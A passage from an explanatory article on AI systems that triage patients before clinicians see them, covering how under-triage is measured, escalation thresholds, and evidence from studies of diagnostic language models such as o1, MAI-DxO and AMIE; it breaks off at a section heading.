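# Diagnostic AI that filters patients before a clinician sees them: safety and assurance in general medicine

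## What a patient filter does and how its misses are counted

A patient filter is a system whose output decides whether a patient gets a clinical assessment, how soon, and from whom. Health services used such filters long before computers. Receptionists ask what an appointment is for, and emergency department nurses decide who goes in first. This is triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and which service should provide it. Triage ends in a disposition, such as an ambulance, a same-day or routine appointment, a trip to the pharmacy, or self-care. Software now does a good part of this sorting, and developers are proposing to use language models (AI systems that are trained on text and can question a patient and write an assessment) for more of it.

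A filter can direct a patient to less urgent care than the case requires (under-triage) or to more urgent care (over-triage). An over-triaged patient soon sees a clinician, who can recognise the false alarm, but an under-triaged patient may not see one at all. The safety of a filter therefore depends heavily on its diverted patients, those it sends away from a clinical review they would otherwise have had, and on the few among them who are seriously ill.

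### From first contact to treatment

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026; several of them work at a company, Atman Labs) uses an invented patient in an argument about language models. She is 41, and her headache began yesterday. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, or that it was the worst of her life, because nobody has asked. Those two details suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed over the surface of the brain that can kill.

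In England, one of her several ways into the National Health Service (NHS) is to fill in an online form for her general practice. Patients sent about 2.7 million of these requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025, according to Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*. A filter reads the form and proposes self-care, a routine or urgent appointment, or the emergency department. She may not be able to avoid the filter by walking in. *Choreographing Triage* (2026), an ethnography of English general practice, opens in a surgery where patients who arrive in person see a notice about online triage on a whiteboard in front of the reception desk.

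She can also ring NHS 111, the free line for urgent problems. A call adviser without clinical training works through questions from a program called NHS Pathways, which then names a service and a time limit. A clinician then triages about half of all callers a second time (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023, *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*). The service also runs online, where users answer the questions themselves. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports 661,987 completed online sessions in April 2024, of which 10% ended in an ambulance, 11% in emergency treatment, 43% in primary care and 8% in self-management.

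If the patient gets an appointment, a language model can interview her before the visit and give the doctor a summary with candidate diagnoses. A filter at this stage screens a different population from one used at first contact. In a study of a hundred such interviews that Sivanathan and colleagues discuss, clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care.

The last place for a filter is the referral letter. *The Use of Triage in Primary Care in the UK* describes the British general practitioner (GP) as the gatekeeper to specialist and hospital care. When a GP refers a patient to a neurologist, a person or a program at the hospital must decide whether the patient comes in this week, waits for months, or gets advice by post. Any scan or treatment comes after that decision. Triage rarely happens at a single moment or in a single place, as Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues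 (2026) note in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, the protocol for an evaluation of AI triage in the NHS. A later step can catch an earlier error, but only if the patient reaches that step.

### Question trees, classifiers and language models

NHS Pathways is a fixed question tree. Each answer determines the next question, and the same answers always lead to the same disposition. Clinicians can inspect every branch before anyone uses the tree. But because the questions are fixed, the tree can use only the answers to questions its designers thought to write.

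A classifier trained on past cases takes recorded features such as age, symptoms and medical history, and returns a number, usually the estimated probability that the patient needs urgent care. Someone must then choose the cut-off above which the service acts. Alamoudi and colleagues cite an Icelandic model of this kind that sorted patients with respiratory symptoms by risk before they came to the clinic.

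A language model accepts the patient's own words, can ask follow-up questions, and answers in prose. That helps people who do not describe their symptoms in textbook terms, such as a man who reports "pressure" when a form asks about chest pain. A recommendation in prose has no visible cut-off, but Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) show in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that a model still behaves as though it had one, and that nobody chose it.

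Actual products mix the three. The AI triage systems that Shaw and colleagues describe combine machine learning with rule-based clinical logic and may also use medical records and the number of available appointments. A product's label is not enough to tell what it does, because AI triage can be part of a symptom checker that patients use at home or of the decision-support software that doctors use.

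### Advising, ordering, deciding

The harm a wrong output can do depends on how the output is used. At the lowest degree of autonomy, the system advises a clinician who sees the patient anyway. A system that orders the queue can do harm even though every patient is still seen, because those at the bottom wait longer, and the delay itself may injure a patient with a bleed in the head. At the next degree, the system makes a decision subject to a second read, in which a clinician reviews each result before it takes effect. In autonomous use, the decision takes effect without a clinician looking at the case.

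Medicine, unlike aviation, has no standard scale for this, according to *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026). *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes three levels and *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) lists six. Both grade a system by how closely people supervise it, and neither has a separate level for ordering the queue. Most clinical AI on sale is assistive or semi-autonomous, the lower two of the four levels in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a report from PHTI, an American institute that assesses health technology. In NHS triage, people still review the final decisions and full automation is not widespread, according to Shaw and colleagues.

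*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on legal liability, distinguishes formal oversight, where the workflow merely includes a review step, from meaningful oversight. Meaningful oversight requires a reviewer who has enough time, information and competence to judge the output and does not habitually accept nearly everything. If the second reader approves each case at a glance, the filter is effectively autonomous.

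### Why the misses stay hidden

Ordinary decision support advises a clinician who is seeing the patient. If the software overlooks a haemorrhage, the doctor may still think of it, and if both miss it, there is still a record of the consultation to review. When a filter wrongly clears an ill patient (a false negative), the log shows only a completed request that ended in self-care, like thousands of others that correctly ended there. The service learns of the miss only if the patient comes back or someone links the request to later events in another organisation's records.

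*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million adult calls in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2013 and 2017 to callers' later hospital use. NHS 111 had advised about 2.77 million of the callers to look after themselves or use primary and community care. Within 48 hours, 289,748 of them (10.5%) went to an emergency department. Hospitals admitted 106,207 of those, or 3.8% of everyone given that advice.

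Not all of these are misses. Some callers will have got worse after a sound decision, and some may have gone to hospital because the GP they had been told to see sent them on. The self-care group also includes people who hung up before they got any advice. The figures cover only people who went to hospital, so they leave out anyone who followed advice to stay at home and came to harm there. Many of the errors that do come to light are found because the patient ignored the filter's advice.

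The evidence on AI is even more limited. Alamoudi and colleagues examined 22 studies from a recent review of AI-supported triage. Nineteen took place in emergency departments or hospitals, three used written cases or interviews in primary care, and none tested such a system on real patient data in primary care. The best counts of missed patients at first contact come from telephone question trees.

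### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a general practice network receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are emergencies. Its filter has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it identifies 95% of the emergencies, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it clears 80% of the other requests.

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 95 | 1,980 | 2,075 |
| Sent away | 5 | 7,920 | 7,925 |
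| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The filter misses five emergencies and escalates 1,980 people needlessly. Its negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who are truly free of the condition, is 7,920 out of 7,925, or 99.94%. This figure is high largely because 99% of these patients had no emergency to begin with. A rule that cleared all 10,000 without assessing them would have a negative predictive value of 99%, and a filter that caught only half of the emergencies would still reach 99.4%.

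Negative predictive value makes a filter look better than it is whenever the condition is rare. Accuracy is more misleading, because the filter sorts 80% of the requests correctly while the rule that sends everyone away scores 99%. Of the usual measures, only sensitivity counts the five missed patients as a share of the hundred who needed help, and calculating it requires knowing about those five. They are hard to find by sampling because they are only one in every 1,585 people the filter cleared.

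*Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) provides the figures for such a table from a filter in use. The study followed 40,261 adults who rang NHS 111 in Yorkshire with suspected COVID-19 between March and June 2020, and linked their calls to hospital records and death registrations. Within 30 days, 1,200 callers had died or needed organ support. The service had sent an ambulance or arranged an urgent assessment for 890 of them, a sensitivity of 74.2%. It had directed the other 310 to self-care or a non-urgent assessment. Negative predictive value was 98.7%, but it would have been 97.0% if the service had directed every caller to self-care or a non-urgent assessment.

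Thirty days is a long time in an infectious illness, so some of the 310 may have been fairly well when they rang. Most were also due a further, non-urgent assessment, while 85 had been told only to look after themselves. Still, about a quarter of the people who came to serious harm had received one of the two milder dispositions, and repeated contact was one factor associated with these misses. Among callers with a bad outcome, those who made three or more contacts had about four times the odds of being a false negative, though the confidence interval is wide (1.7 to 9.7).

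Any such table depends on knowing which patients were emergencies, and there are several ways to decide that. Marincowitz and colleagues used what happened to the patients afterwards. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) used the urgency level that emergency nurses had assigned on a five-step scale, and counted a prediction as under-triage when it was less urgent than the nurse's level. The paper acknowledges that the nurses' levels are not a perfect gold standard; a model that repeats a nurse's mistake is scored as correct. Clinicians also don't agree closely with each other. In Sexton and colleagues' data on secondary triage, where all the nurses used the same software, the odds of choosing an urgent outcome were 55 times higher for nurses near the top of the range than for those near the bottom.

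Written cases labeled by a panel of doctors avoid some of this when the panel is sure of its labels. Yamin and colleagues measured how well language models ranked such cases by risk. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen non-emergency. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 when only the clear-cut emergencies counted as emergencies. They scored between 0.88 and 0.94 when the researchers used a larger set and also counted cases where the doctors agreed on urgency but were unsure about sending the patient to an emergency department.

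### The escalation threshold

The same filter can trade missed emergencies against false alarms by escalating more readily or less. How readily it should do so follows from what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a patient is in danger, C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Sending the patient away has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

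(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

and rearranging gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the service should escalate patients whose chance of having the condition is above 1 in 11. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

Pauker and Kassirer described the threshold rule in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, for the choice between treating a patient and not treating. In the notation of *The threshold model revisited*, U₁ and U₂ are the utilities of treating a sick patient and a healthy one, and U₃ and U₄ are the utilities of not treating them. A miss loses U₁ − U₃ in utility, a needless treatment loses U₄ − U₂, and setting the expected utilities of treating and not treating equal gives the formula above. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit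 of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the threshold to other decisions, including referral to a higher level of care, which is the decision a patient filter makes.

The relative harm of misses and false alarms also determines whether a filter is worth having. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 200, the filter in the table causes 2,980 units (five misses and 1,980 false alarms), compared with 9,900 for escalating everyone and 20,000 for sending everyone away. If a miss counts as ten units, the filter causes 2,030 and sending everyone away causes only 1,000. The two options are equal when a miss is about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. A service that sets the ratio lower than that would do better, by its own standards, to switch this filter off and escalate nobody.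 Few would accept that, which suggests that most people's ratio is well above 21.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) made this kind of comparison on written cases from Nigerian primary care, using three language models and some naive rules. When the weighting emphasised emergencies, the rule "refer everyone now" beat all three models, with an expected cost of 0.70 against 0.91 for the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the weighting was meant to protect a stretched health system, Llama 3.1 8B came first, a small model that tended to under-triage cases in the middle tier of urgency. A third model came first under a balanced weighting. A league table of triage systems is therefore of little use unless it states its cost ratio.

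Data alone cannot determine the right cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues accept that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public payer may reasonably want different ratios, but they object to leaving the ratio unstated. For 1,248 variants of written cases, they asked each model, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. From these pairs of answers, they worked out which cost ratio best explained each model's choices. The ratios varied widely between models, and even within one model when they changed how much reasoning it did. A clinic that installs such a model without a stated priority adopts a ratio that nobody chose.

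The formula also needs *p* to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often patients given that probability turn out to be emergencies. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated. They propose choosing the cut-off empirically, from a modest sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. That seems workable for a threshold of one in eleven. It is much harder at 0.5%, because a thousand patients exactly at that threshold would include about five emergencies, and a modest sample may include none.

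### Likely diagnoses and dangerous ones

For illustration, what the woman with the headache has typed so far might imply a 70% chance of a tension-type headache, 28% of migraine, 1% of a subarachnoid haemorrhage and 1% of any other dangerous cause. A system that acts on the most likely diagnosis would send her home with painkillers. In cases like hers, it would usually be right about the diagnosis, and the cause would be harmless 98% of the time. But her 2% chance of a dangerous cause is four times the threshold for a ratio of 200 to one, so she should be escalated.

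The most likely diagnosis is the wrong basis for a disposition because it doesn't account for the consequences of being wrong. It also covers only one condition, while the combined risk from several conditions can be serious even when none of them ranks near the top of the list. Alamoudi and colleagues note that triage in primary care aims to set a priority, not to establish a diagnosis. A filter can therefore have excellent diagnostic accuracy, the figure developers most often report, and still send the wrong people home. In the case Sivanathan and colleagues describe, the tool names subarachnoid haemorrhage when prompted but still assigns the woman to routine follow-up.

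They describe safe triage as a sequence of decisions. A question is worth asking in that sequence if its answer could move the patient across the threshold. In this case, asking whether the pain peaked within seconds would probably be enough to decide. A yes would raise the probability of a haemorrhage far above 0.5%, and a no would lower it, perhaps enough for a same-day appointment to be sufficient. A question that only helps to tell migraine from tension headache could not move the patient across the threshold, however much it improved the diagnosis.

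### What over-triage costs

A threshold of 0.5% means that, at the margin, a service escalates about 200 people who are well for each one who is ill. Sivanathan and colleagues want misses weighted far more heavily, but accept that this can lead to crowded emergency departments, cascades of investigation and alarm fatigue. In their view, a system that responds to uncertainty by referring everyone has only replaced one indiscriminate rule with another.

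Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111's algorithms may over-triage as a precaution when information is limited. Sexton and colleagues compared the urgency that call advisers had assigned with the urgency that nurses chose on ringing back, for 98,946 calls. The nurses downgraded 74% of them. Of the calls marked for care within an hour, they downgraded 92%, and 17% went down to self-care or no urgency. Nurses had to make each of those calls while any caller with a real emergency waited in the same queue. In the example of 10,000 requests, 95 emergencies share their queue with 1,980 false alarms, so a clinician who takes cases in order handles about 22 for every emergency. If that queue grows long enough, over-triage delays care for real emergencies, as under-triage does. The harm from each false alarm then rises with the number of alarms, whereas the formula assumes it is constant.

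Some patients also disregard the warnings. Lewis and colleagues found that about three in ten callers whom NHS 111 told to attend an emergency department did not go to one within 48 hours. Of those who did, hospitals admitted 15.8%, while 16.5% needed nothing that an emergency department provides.

A cautious filter can still underestimate how urgently some patients need care. The nurses in Sexton and colleagues' study also upgraded 12% of the calls, and 2% became emergencies. Among calls marked for care within 24 hours, the nurses moved 9% up to care within two hours or faster, and calls about chest pain had the highest odds of an upgrade. The study did not follow the patients, so it cannot show whether the nurses' decisions were more accurate than the question tree's. If the nurses were broadly right, the first triage was too cautious with most callers and not cautious enough with some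 of the sickest, and moving the threshold would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

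## How diagnostic language models moved from written cases to real patients

The strongest evidence for language models in medicine concerns diagnosis. Researchers first tested them on cases from medical journals, then on hospital records and on actors playing patients, and in 2025 on people who had booked urgent appointments at a clinic in Boston. The models did well at each step. How well these results apply to filtering patients depends on how much information someone had already gathered for the models and which patients the researchers excluded.

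### Cases from the journals

For decades, researchers have tested diagnostic software on clinicopathological conferences, puzzling real hospital cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for doctors to reason through. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave 143 of these cases to o1-preview, an early version of a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. The researchers also asked which test to order next in 136 of the cases, and the model chose correctly in 87.5% of them. Some of the cases may have been in its training data. It included the correct diagnosis slightly more often for cases from before its training data ended (79.8%) than for later ones (73.5%), but the difference could easily be due to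 chance.

By the time a model receives a conference case, a doctor has already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the first tests and decided which findings belong in the write-up. For the woman with the headache, the write-up would include the fact that her pain peaked within seconds, which nobody had asked her about. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues accept that tidy cases may overstate how well models perform on messier clinical data. Researchers at Mass General Brigham found that the models they tested identified the final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given full information, but did poorly at the earlier steps.

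The o1 study also tested how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses o1-preview named. These are dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider even when they are unlikely. The test used 18 teaching cases for which an earlier study had listed the cannot-miss diagnoses. Each case reveals a virtual patient in stages, and the model received only the first stage, the information available at triage. It named 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses in the median case, but 62% or fewer in about a quarter of the cases. Overall, it did not do significantly better than GPT-4 (an older model), senior physicians or physicians in training.

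On the same teaching cases, the model's written reasoning earned full marks in 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for the senior physicians, but the model had no clear advantage in naming the conditions that might kill the patient. That comparison used only eighteen cases, so it could have missed a real difference in either direction. Even a complete list of those conditions would not determine the patient's disposition, as the headache case showed.

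The researchers also tested the model's probability estimates, which the escalation threshold acts on. For five primary care cases, they compared its estimates of the probability of disease, before and after a test result, with estimates from 553 clinicians and with reference values from the medical literature. The model did about as well as GPT-4 or slightly better, and its estimates varied much less than the clinicians'. For a suspected heart problem, its estimates after the test were also substantially more accurate than the clinicians'. Consistency would be useful in a filter, because two patients with the same story should get the same answer. But consistent estimates aren't necessarily calibrated, and five cases are too few to establish that they are.

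### A system that has to ask

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the subject of a paper in *Science* in October 2026, starts with a short summary of a case instead of the full account. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the rest of the file and releases a finding only when the system requests it. In MAI-DxO, a language model imitates a panel of doctors by playing several roles. The roles propose diagnoses, challenge each other's conclusions and choose the next question or test, considering its price. This cycle repeats until the system commits to a diagnosis. Lapid, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, contrasts this with existing medical models, which typically receive all the symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once.

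*Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes the main results from the paper's abstract. On 304 conference cases, the system reached the correct diagnosis 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 cases from emergency department records, the system was correct 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%.

The physicians' score depends heavily on the help they had. Without reference materials, they got 22% of the conference cases right. In an earlier version of the study, described in Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds*, 21 physicians worked without the internet and averaged 20%. Claims that the system is about four times as accurate as doctors compare it with physicians working under these conditions. Both versions also used generalists, who in practice would refer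 many such patients to a specialist.

Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. According to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the complex cases right, at an estimated $8,400 per case. Adding MAI-DxO, the simulated panel, raised accuracy by about four percentage points and lowered the cost by about $3,000. On the emergency cases, it made almost no difference to accuracy or cost. A hospital could therefore get most of the diagnostic benefit from a general-purpose model.

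MAI-DxO has to decide what to ask, but its questions are answered by a gatekeeper working from a written case file. Unlike real patients, the gatekeeper doesn't misunderstand questions, forget symptoms or play them down. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that when the file has no answer, the gatekeeper may generate one, so part of the evidence for a diagnosis may never have come from a patient.

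The conference cases also include no healthy or mildly ill people, so they cannot show how many such people a filter would escalate. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged this omission in the earlier version of the study and said it was unclear how often the system would raise a false alarm.

### Emergency records from admitted patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues also tested o1, the full version of the model, on the unedited records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two specialists in internal medicine read the same text at three points in each patient's stay, and each time listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When the researchers asked them to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%, so the blinding seems to have worked.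 The table gives the share of patients whose list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, where the least information was available. This looks encouraging for a filter, but a nurse had already done much of the assessment. According to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the triage record included the nurse's note, a presumptive diagnosis and an urgency score, as well as the patient's age, main complaint and vital signs.

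The choice of patients is a more serious limitation. According to the preprint, the researchers drew the cases at random from people who came to the emergency department over two weeks and were admitted to general medicine or intensive care. A program that always answered "admit" would have agreed with the hospital on all 76. The sample excludes patients who were sent home, both the many for whom that was right and the few for whom it was a mistake. Those few are the closest match to the ill patients whom a filter wrongly sends away. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and note that decisions in an emergency department often depend more on triage and disposition than on diagnostic accuracy.

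MAI-DxO's emergency cases have the same gap. They come from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a database of about 425,000 emergency department stays between 2011 and 2019, also at Beth Israel. All 325 patients in the test were admitted to hospital. Libnanews adds that the set excludes direct admissions to intensive care and keeps only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. It therefore leaves out some of the sickest patients as well as everyone who went home. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, nearly one in five of the reference diagnoses Microsoft scored against is wrong, which makes a score of 80% hard to interpret.

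### Actors with a script

The model did not talk to a patient in any of these tests. Google built its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) to do so, and first tested it with trained actors in simulated consultations. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, report that AMIE matched or exceeded primary care physicians in diagnostic accuracy and conversation quality. Google later extended it to scenarios with several visits, in which it has to plan tests and treatment from clinical guidelines and the patient's history. Repeated visits are closer to ordinary care, but if a filter sends the patient away, the later visits may not happen.

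The physicians in these simulations could only type, which put them at a disadvantage. Using actors made the task easier in one respect, because an actor works from a scenario that lists the relevant symptoms and was written by someone who knows the diagnosis. Real patients may not know which of their symptoms matter, and they may not trust the system enough to mention them. Real patients who later talked to AMIE rated the conversation lower than actors had, and fewer than half found the system honest and trustworthy or expected it to keep their information confidential.

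### A hundred conversations at a Boston clinic

Those ratings come from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which tested AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel between April and November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. Every participant had booked an urgent appointment and chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before it.

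AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models without additional medical training. Throughout the chat, it maintained a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a record of missing information and a draft plan. The interview had five phases. During intake, AMIE collected basic details and the main complaint. During history-taking, it generated each question from the possible diagnoses and the missing information. In the third phase, diagnostic validation, it asked questions to distinguish between the remaining diagnoses, then gave the patient a summary to correct. In the fourth, it presented its assessment as possibilities to discuss with the doctor. During the wrap-up, the patient could keep asking questions, and AMIE sometimes revised its assessment in response. AMIE chose its own questions mainly to reach a diagnosis, and these are not always the questions whose answers could change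 whether a patient is escalated.

A physician watched each conversation live on a shared screen and had to stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the chat caused the patient serious distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 completed surveys, doctors reported that they had no chance to read them.

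Of the 114 patients who started the conversation, 100 completed it and 98 of those went to their appointment. No supervisor stopped a conversation. Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's answers read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 56% of the 98 cases, in its top three in 75% and in its top seven in 90%. It had listed nothing close for the other ten patients.

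A laboratory result, scan or other test supported only 46 of the final diagnoses. The other 52 were presumptive, and many were for complaints that may have gone away without treatment. These presumptive diagnoses were largely the doctor's own judgement, and the doctor had often read AMIE's list before making them. If the doctor adopted a wrong suggestion from the list, the study could have counted it as correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in this group than in the group with tests, but not significantly.

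Physicians who compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors', without knowing which was which, found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had more information, since they could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study had no control group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improves on the clinic's usual workflow.

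An exploratory analysis in the clinic study is more relevant to filtering than the accuracy figures. AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses rose during the conversation whether or not they were correct, and its level of confidence did not predict its accuracy. In this study, the model's confidence would therefore not have helped a service decide which patients to clear and which to escalate.

### What zero stops can show

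Zero events in a small sample leave room for a fairly high true rate. Suppose that a share *r* of all such conversations would lead a supervisor to stop the chat. The probability of seeing no stops in 100 independent conversations is

(1 − *r*)^100.

Setting the probability of no stops in 100 conversations to 5%, the conventional cut-off for a surprising result, gives *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), which is 2.95%. The study is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If the rate were 1%, a study of this size would still record no stops 37% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

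The number of stops also excludes three remarks that supervisors made to patients without stopping the chat. One supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Another clarified some symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. The third explained when the patient should seek emergency care.

The last two remarks are a red-flag check and safety-netting (telling patients which changes should make them seek help again). Both are part of a filter's job, and in these two conversations a physician thought AMIE's version needed something added. In autonomous use, no supervisor would be there to add it. Two such conversations in a hundred are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%.

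The patients also knew that a physician was watching. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues accept that this may have made the results look better, for instance because patients were less likely to challenge AMIE with claims they had found online.

### The patients nobody tested

The 3% limit applies only to people like those in the study. The clinic's triage staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. They all had a single main complaint, English listed as their primary language and an account on the clinic's online portal. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervision didn't work with phones. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits in those months, but only 39% of the participants gave their age as 50 or over.

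Most of these restrictions are reasonable. A first study should not test an unproven system on a patient with crushing chest pain, and the hospital ethics board's rules excluded pregnant patients. But the restrictions exclude many of the people in whom a missed diagnosis would be most dangerous or most likely. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues state that AMIE's ability to direct real patients to emergency care has not been studied.

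The screening also missed two of the 114 patients who started the chat. Staff had already checked their eligibility, but the reason for the visit in their record was not what they wanted to discuss, and during the chat their concerns turned out to be related to pregnancy or mental health. Such patients would reach a filter at first contact without any prior screening, and a form that asks only for the reason for the request would miss what they had come about.

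The emergency records in the hospital studies cover only patients ill enough for the hospital to keep, while the clinic study includes only patients whom staff had judged well enough to wait. A filter has to tell these groups apart, but none of these studies tested the same model on both and recorded where it would have sent them. All the hospital and clinic patients also came from one medical centre in Boston.

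Given a good written history of a hard case, language models name the disease correctly more often than generalist physicians do. On ordinary urgent complaints, AMIE's diagnoses were about as good as those of doctors who had more information. If a filter built on such a model sends the wrong people home, a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason.

Testing the filtering itself would take far more patients. To show with 95% confidence that a filter catches at least 95% of emergencies, a study needs 59 emergencies with no misses, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. If one request in a hundred is an emergency, the study needs about 5,900 requests and reliable follow-up of everyone the filter clears. Showing that the filter catches at least 99% would take 299 emergencies with no misses, or about 30,000 requests.

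Google announced a larger trial in February 2026 with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. Schaekermann and Chen describe a randomised study of virtual care that would recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare the AI with standard clinical practice, subject to ethics board approval. This would provide the control group that the clinic study lacked. The announcement gives no sample size or outcome measures. The trial will provide evidence about filtering only if the AI can influence who sees a clinician and the researchers follow up the patients who don't.

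Microsoft's next study comes closer to testing AI that filters patients before a clinician sees them. Lapid reports that it will test how well MAI-DxO triages patients in emergency department waiting rooms at Beth Israel, where some people will go home and others need treatment at once. According to Libnanews, the researchers will compare the system's assessments with those of independent physicians. If they use no other standard, anything that both the system and the physicians miss will count as agreement.

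## Why language models underestimate urgency

A language model that can name a subarachnoid haemorrhage in a written case may still send home a patient who has one. It can go wrong at any stage of the consultation. The patient may omit a detail and the model may not ask about it. The model may give too much weight to the first complaint or to a friend's reassurance, and stay confident throughout. Its advice may be less urgent than its own explanation supports. Most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, and is stronger for some of these faults than for others.

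### What the patient leaves out

The woman with the headache also leaves out that it began suddenly as she lifted a suitcase. In Sivanathan and colleagues' account, the model assigns her to routine follow-up and advises that she does not need a lumbar puncture, a test of the spinal fluid that can reveal a haemorrhage. It correctly interprets what she typed, but it treats symptoms she has not mentioned as symptoms she does not have.

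A clinician with so little information would consider more diagnoses, investigate at a lower level of suspicion, and ask questions before deciding. Sivanathan and colleagues attribute the model's failure to do this to its training. A model first learns to continue text with the most probable words, and developers then tune it towards answers that people prefer. They argue that neither stage teaches it that a missed haemorrhage does far more harm than a needless scan. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Eight of the thirteen authors list the AI company Atman Labs as an affiliation, although the paper declares no conflict of interest. The measurements they cite from other groups are better evidence than their argument.

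*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 people decided what care to seek in common medical scenarios. Some participants consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever resources they normally would. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when the researchers gave them a curated account. The figure fell below 34.5% when participants described the problem in conversation, and people with a model did no better than the control group.

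In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a diagnostic safety specialist who did not take part in the trial, thinks both users and models contributed to the drop. Users entered incomplete information or misinterpreted the answers. The models focused narrowly on a single term or responded inconsistently to similar symptoms. Sivanathan and colleagues add that a model often named the correct condition during the conversation, but that condition was missing from the final decision. A filter that assigns the disposition itself avoids part of this problem because the patient doesn't have to interpret a list of diagnoses, but it still depends on the information the patient provides.

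The participants were acting out a scenario. They may have found it easier to report the relevant details than a frightened patient would, or harder, because they could not feel the symptoms. The models date from 2024. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the research used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since dealt with some of the concerns.

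### Questions the model does not ask

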